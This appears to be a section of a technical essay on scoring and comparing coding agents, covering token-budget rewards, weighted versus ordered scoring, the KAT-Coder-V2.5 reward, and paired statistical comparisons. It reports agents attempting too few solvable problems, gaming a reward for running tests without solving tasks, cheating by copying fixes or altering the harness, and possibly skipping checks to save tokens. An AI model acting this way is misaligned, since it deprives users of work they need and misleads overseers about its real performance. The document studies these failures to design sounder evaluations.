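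An agent that knows what each action costs can still choose badly. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) built USACOArena, a contest of 12 programming problems in which tokens, hints and local tests all cost credits. Elapsed time can also cost credits, but they made it free when comparing models. The score decides the ranking and credits only break ties, so an agent gains nothing by skipping a problem it could solve within its budget.

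Even so, GPT-5-Codex attempted few problems, and most of its submissions were correct. Its best score was 29, compared with 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini tried more problems and won 70% of the contests. Halving the budget cut Gemini's average score from 13.2 to 8.3, while doubling it made no difference. These are 2025 models, but the contest shows that an agent can be too cautious even when the scoring doesn't reward caution.

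### Whether agents save on testing first

An agent can easily save tokens by testing less, because it can often pass without checking its work. Suppose an agent's attempts use 400,000 tokens, and running the old tests before submitting would add 100,000. If the token penalty applies only to passing attempts, the factor $1 - 0.5t$, with $t$ in millions of tokens, falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Running the tests is then worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by at least a fifteenth, for example from 50% to 53.3%. If the old tests find only faults that the grader's tests miss, running them never raises the reward, so any token penalty favors skipping them.

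The HERO results don't settle whether rewarding an agent for using fewer tokens makes it skip checks. HERO's higher success rates suggest that the agents kept the checks that mattered for the benchmark's tests, but those rates don't show whether the agents dropped others. This is worth investigating because HERO's penalty on individual steps applies to the fifth of steps in which the model was most certain of what to write, and running a test suite is often a predictable step. Li and colleagues penalized those steps because they found more repeated commands and needless exploration there.

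An agent rewarded for running tests can collect the reward by running tests it doesn't need. In another *RLVP* experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model earned reward for running tests and making edits, and lost reward for editing without testing. By the end of training, it ran tests 7.6 times per attempt in one run and 12.9 times in the other, but still solved essentially no tasks.

A trainer could instead exempt a few test runs per attempt from the token penalty. Tracking how often the agent runs tests during training also helps, as does running each project's full test suite on a sample of passing changes. If token use falls and the success rate holds, but the full suite finds more broken code than before, the agent is cutting back on checks that its users need.

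## Combining the signals and deciding between two agents

For each attempt, an evaluator may know whether the agent cheated, which target and regression tests its code passed, and how many tokens it used. A weighted sum multiplies each result by a chosen weight and adds the products. An ordered rule compares attempts on one result at a time, using later results only to break ties on earlier ones.

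### A weighted sum and an ordered rule

The evaluator first checks whether each attempt is valid. An attempt that copied the published fix or altered the harness fails, and the evaluator reruns one that crashed because of the test machine. A valid attempt must then pass every target and regression test. Finally, the evaluator ranks the passing attempts by token cost.

The weighted sum gives a weight of 0.5 to the share of target tests passed, 0.3 to the share of regression tests passed, and 0.2 to the token saving, which is 1 minus the attempt's tokens in millions. The table shows each attempt's rank under four scores:

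| Attempt | Target tests only | All tests pooled | Ordered rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 1 | 2 (0.92) |
| B | 1 (tie) | 5 | Fails | 1 (0.97) |
| C | 4 | 3 | Fails | 3 (0.89) |
| D | 5 | 4 | Fails | 4 (0.86) |
| E | 7 | 6 | Fails | 7 (0.68) |
| F | 8 | 7 | Fails | 8 (0.50) |
| G | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 2 | 5 (0.82) |
| H | 6 | 8 | Fails | 6 (0.73) |

The order of E, F and H changes between columns, but this hardly matters because nobody would merge any of them. The errors in the weighted sum are more serious. It ranks B above A because B's token saving outweighs the penalty for the three features it broke, and it ranks the incomplete fixes C and D above G, which resolves the task. Used as a training reward, the sum would give B an advantage of +1.19, A +0.87 and G only +0.17.

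Adjusting the weights can fix this, but only by making token cost almost irrelevant. One broken regression test lowers the sum by 0.3/200, or 0.0015, so the weight on token savings would have to drop from 0.2 to at most 0.0015 for a resolved attempt always to beat an unresolved one. On a task with 2,000 regression tests, it would have to be at most 0.00015. The ordered rule ranks resolved attempts above unresolved ones on every task without using weights.

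Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common in rewards for software tasks. PPO-Coder, for example, adds test results to two measures of the program's structural similarity to a reference solution. Masud and colleagues warn against sums in which a proxy such as structural similarity can make up for failed tests, and recommend making other rewards conditional on correctness. Posterior-GRPO does this by rewarding good reasoning only if the code passes.

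### KAT-Coder-V2.5's three-part reward

The ordered rule gives all six failures the same score, so using it as a training reward creates the sparse-reward problem described earlier. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (July 2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a reward that keeps a strict test for success and adds other signals.

The core score has the highest weight, and an attempt earns it only by passing every target test and every regression test. Whether or not it succeeds, the attempt is penalized for repeated text, garbled characters, malformed or misplaced tool calls, repeated calls to one tool in a single turn, too many parallel calls, and temporary files left in the repository.

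Failed attempts can also earn credit for finding the right files and for passing some tests. The file credit is an F₂ score, which combines precision (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved), with more weight on recall. If two files are relevant, an agent that retrieves both along with eight irrelevant ones scores 0.56, the same as an agent that retrieves one of the two and nothing else.

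The report's main text gives test credit for passing any subset of the tests, but its table of rewards requires progress "without introducing regressions". If regression tests count toward the credit, even F earns some, so anyone copying this design should count only target tests and require that no old test breaks.

A separate judge model checks for habits that fixed rules can't easily check, such as reproducing the bug and running relevant regression tests after the fix. The team trained this judge on attempts that people had labeled. Its reward is the share of real violations it finds, minus a penalty for each false alarm.

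The team doesn't publish the weights, so it's unclear whether a successful attempt with many penalties can score below a failed attempt with few. If the core score were worth 1 and each of seven penalties could reach 0.2, a successful attempt could score as low as −0.4.

The team's clearest measurements are of the sandbox that runs the code. An audit found that about 16% of early training attempts had at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. One bug gave wrong test verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. In the invented example, one wrong verdict on A would change its advantage from +1.73 to −0.38. Checking the grader is therefore a better first step than tuning the weights. The team reports losing considerable time to tuning before it found the sandbox faults.

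The evidence for the reward itself is much weaker. The team reports that it raises pass rates and reduces token use, and shows total reward rising during training, but doesn't test the reward with any of its parts removed. The finished model scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. It had also learned from five specialist models, so its score doesn't show what the reward contributed. Masud and colleagues recommend retraining without each component in turn and reporting how much the results depend on the weights.

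### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

To rank agents instead of attempts, the ordered rule has to treat small differences in success rate as ties. Two agents almost never have exactly the same success rate, so otherwise token cost would almost never affect the ranking. The evaluator has to decide how large a difference in success matters, and then determine whether the measured difference is larger than that or just noise.

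Scores usually vary more across tasks than across agents. *UserSWE* (2026) ran 11 agents on the same 72 tasks, and the standard deviation of its main score was 0.283 across tasks but 0.073 across agents. If both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task, which removes most of the variation caused by task difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these paired differences with their standard errors.

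Pairing two agents' results on each task can change the conclusion. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 6.1 percentage points more of the 280 chains than Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 alone completed 38 chains, Opus 5 alone completed 21, and both had the same result on the other 221. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 21 would occur 3.6% of the time. An unpaired test on the same results gives a probability of 16%.

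Suppose a team runs its current agent and a new one on the same 100 tasks, four times each. The current agent succeeds in 208 of 400 attempts (52%) and the new one in 232 (58%). For each task, the team subtracts the current agent's passes from the new agent's:

| Difference in passes (of 4) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 5 | 14 | 47 | 19 | 10 | 4 |

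Dividing each difference by four gives a difference in success rate. The mean of these is $\bar d$ = 0.060 and their standard deviation is $s_d$ = 0.289. With $n$ = 100 tasks, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.98\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.060 \pm 0.057$$

The new agent is therefore between 0.3 and 11.7 points better. If each agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks, an unpaired comparison of the same results would give an interval from about −5 to +17 points.

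The $n$ in the formula is the number of tasks, because four attempts at one task don't provide the same information as one attempt at each of four tasks. An evaluator who treated the new agent's 400 attempts as independent would report its success rate as 58% ± 4.8 points, but the interval calculated by task is ± 7.9 points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) avoids this mistake by averaging three repeats into one value per task.

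More attempts per task make the comparison more precise, but more tasks help more. In this example, doubling the attempts to eight per task would narrow the interval for the difference from ± 5.7 points to about ± 4.6. Using the same extra compute to run 100 more tasks would narrow it to about ± 4.0. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark set in a game engine, shows that having few tasks limits a comparison even with 16 attempts at each. With 84 tasks, a typical pair of models had to differ by 9.2 points for a paired comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by 18.3 points for an unpaired one.

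Related tasks also provide less information than independent ones. The 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, so the researchers recalculated the intervals for each model's overall score, treating each world as one unit, and their conclusions held. An evaluator can treat each repository the same way when scoring repository tasks.

A single task can also account for much of the difference between two agents, so per-task scores are worth checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one setup led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

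### Pass, fail and inconclusive

An interval often leaves the decision open. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse, therefore adds "inconclusive" to the verdicts pass and fail. An agent passes if the whole interval around its success rate is at or above a required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose an agent has to reach 85% and succeeds in 90% of its trials. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 trials and 83% after 100, so neither result is conclusive. After 200 trials it is just over 85%, and the agent passes.

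The same verdicts apply to a difference between two agents. If the team in the example would switch only for a gain of at least 3 points, the interval from 0.3 to 11.7 is inconclusive. If the true gain is 6 points, the team would need about 730 tasks for an 80% chance of a pass. But if the team plans to release the new agent unless it is more than 3 points worse, the result is already a pass, because the whole interval is above −3. The team should choose between these criteria before it sees the results.

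Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two agents are equal. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found that Claude's pass rates were between 53.3% and 55.6% with and without files of project guidance. The test for any effect gave a p-value of 1.0, but 15 tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain. The study calls two setups equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference is within a stated margin. An evaluator applying the ordered rule can use the same standard, and choose between agents on cost once their success rates are equivalent.

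Bhardwaj's own rule for comparing two versions is less strict. It counts an observed drop as a regression if it is statistically significant and at least the chosen minimum, but chance in sampling can push the observed drop past that minimum. The rule also treats all trials as independent, which suits repeated runs of one task better than a benchmark of many tasks.

Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, which checks the results after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. By his formulas, deciding whether a 90% success rate has fallen to 80% takes about 54 trials on average, roughly half as many as a test of fixed size. His worked example gives 34 trials for an agent that has become worse, which doesn't match the formula. An ordinary 95% interval can't be used this way, because checking it after every trial and stopping once it shows a difference produces false alarms far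 more than 5% of the time.

His experiments don't show that the framework catches a coding agent that has become worse. In the cost comparison, every agent's pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no drop to detect. The 86% detection rate he reports is for changes in behavior, such as using more tokens or steps, and those changes may be harmless. His trials also averaged only about 100 to 560 tokens each. The three verdicts use standard statistics, though, and don't depend on these experiments.

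### Releases that passed their own tests

A harness's ordinary software tests check its code, and they can all pass while the agent gets worse. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model, running each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The share of tasks resolved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. In one release, published a day after the previous one, token use rose by 52% while the share resolved stayed at 26.0%. That release rewrote the search tools and changed how the model sees tool output. Both changes passed all the project's automated checks, which didn't measure token use or task success.

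The evidence that individual releases resolved fewer tasks is weaker. Two runs of the same release gave the same result on only 87.7% of tasks. With that much variation between runs, two equally good releases can differ by about 7 points by chance, and the scores of 35 equally good releases could span roughly 10 points. Some of the observed 16-point range is probably real, but the study's data aren't enough to tell reliably which releases were worse.

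A project can catch such changes by running the old and new harness on a fixed set of tasks with the same model, then comparing tokens, regressions and success on each task. Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Ten releases in a row could each lose 2 points and pass a check that allows a 3-point loss, even though the total loss is 20 points. The project should also compare each new release with a fixed older one.

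### Which score to use

Public comparisons include many agents, which increases the chance of a false result. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, a 5% test would report a difference for one or two pairs on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for every pair tested, including those the evaluator doesn't plan to report. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight agents on 265 tasks and found no significant difference among the top four, so a leaderboard should show them as tied.

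A more detailed score can distinguish more pairs of agents, but it may measure something different. *UserSWE* distinguished 17 of its 55 pairs with a score that gives less credit for longer conversations, but only 5 by whether the agent resolved the task. The agents in the extra pairs differ partly in speed, which matters only to some users.

The table applies these choices to four common uses:

| Use | Score | Check to run beside it | Sign that the score has failed |
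|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent | Reward for valid attempts that pass all target and regression tests, with a small token discount among passes | Complete successes on separate tasks, and human review of a random sample of passes | Reward rises while complete successes on separate tasks stay flat |
| Choosing a release | Paired difference in success from the current release, with a margin set in advance | Tokens per task, regressions, and a comparison with a fixed older release | Every release passes, but the latest is worse than the fixed older one |
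| Public comparison | Pass@1 with paired intervals, the harness and limits, and results for each task | An audit of passing attempts, the cheating rate, and tokens per task | The ranking changes when someone repairs the tests or rejects cheating attempts |
| Buying an agent | Success on the buyer's own tasks within the budget, including the step that picks which attempt to keep | Cost per solved task, separately for easy and hard tasks, and review of accepted changes | The agent looks cheap because it gives up on hard tasks, or reviewers reject changes that passed |
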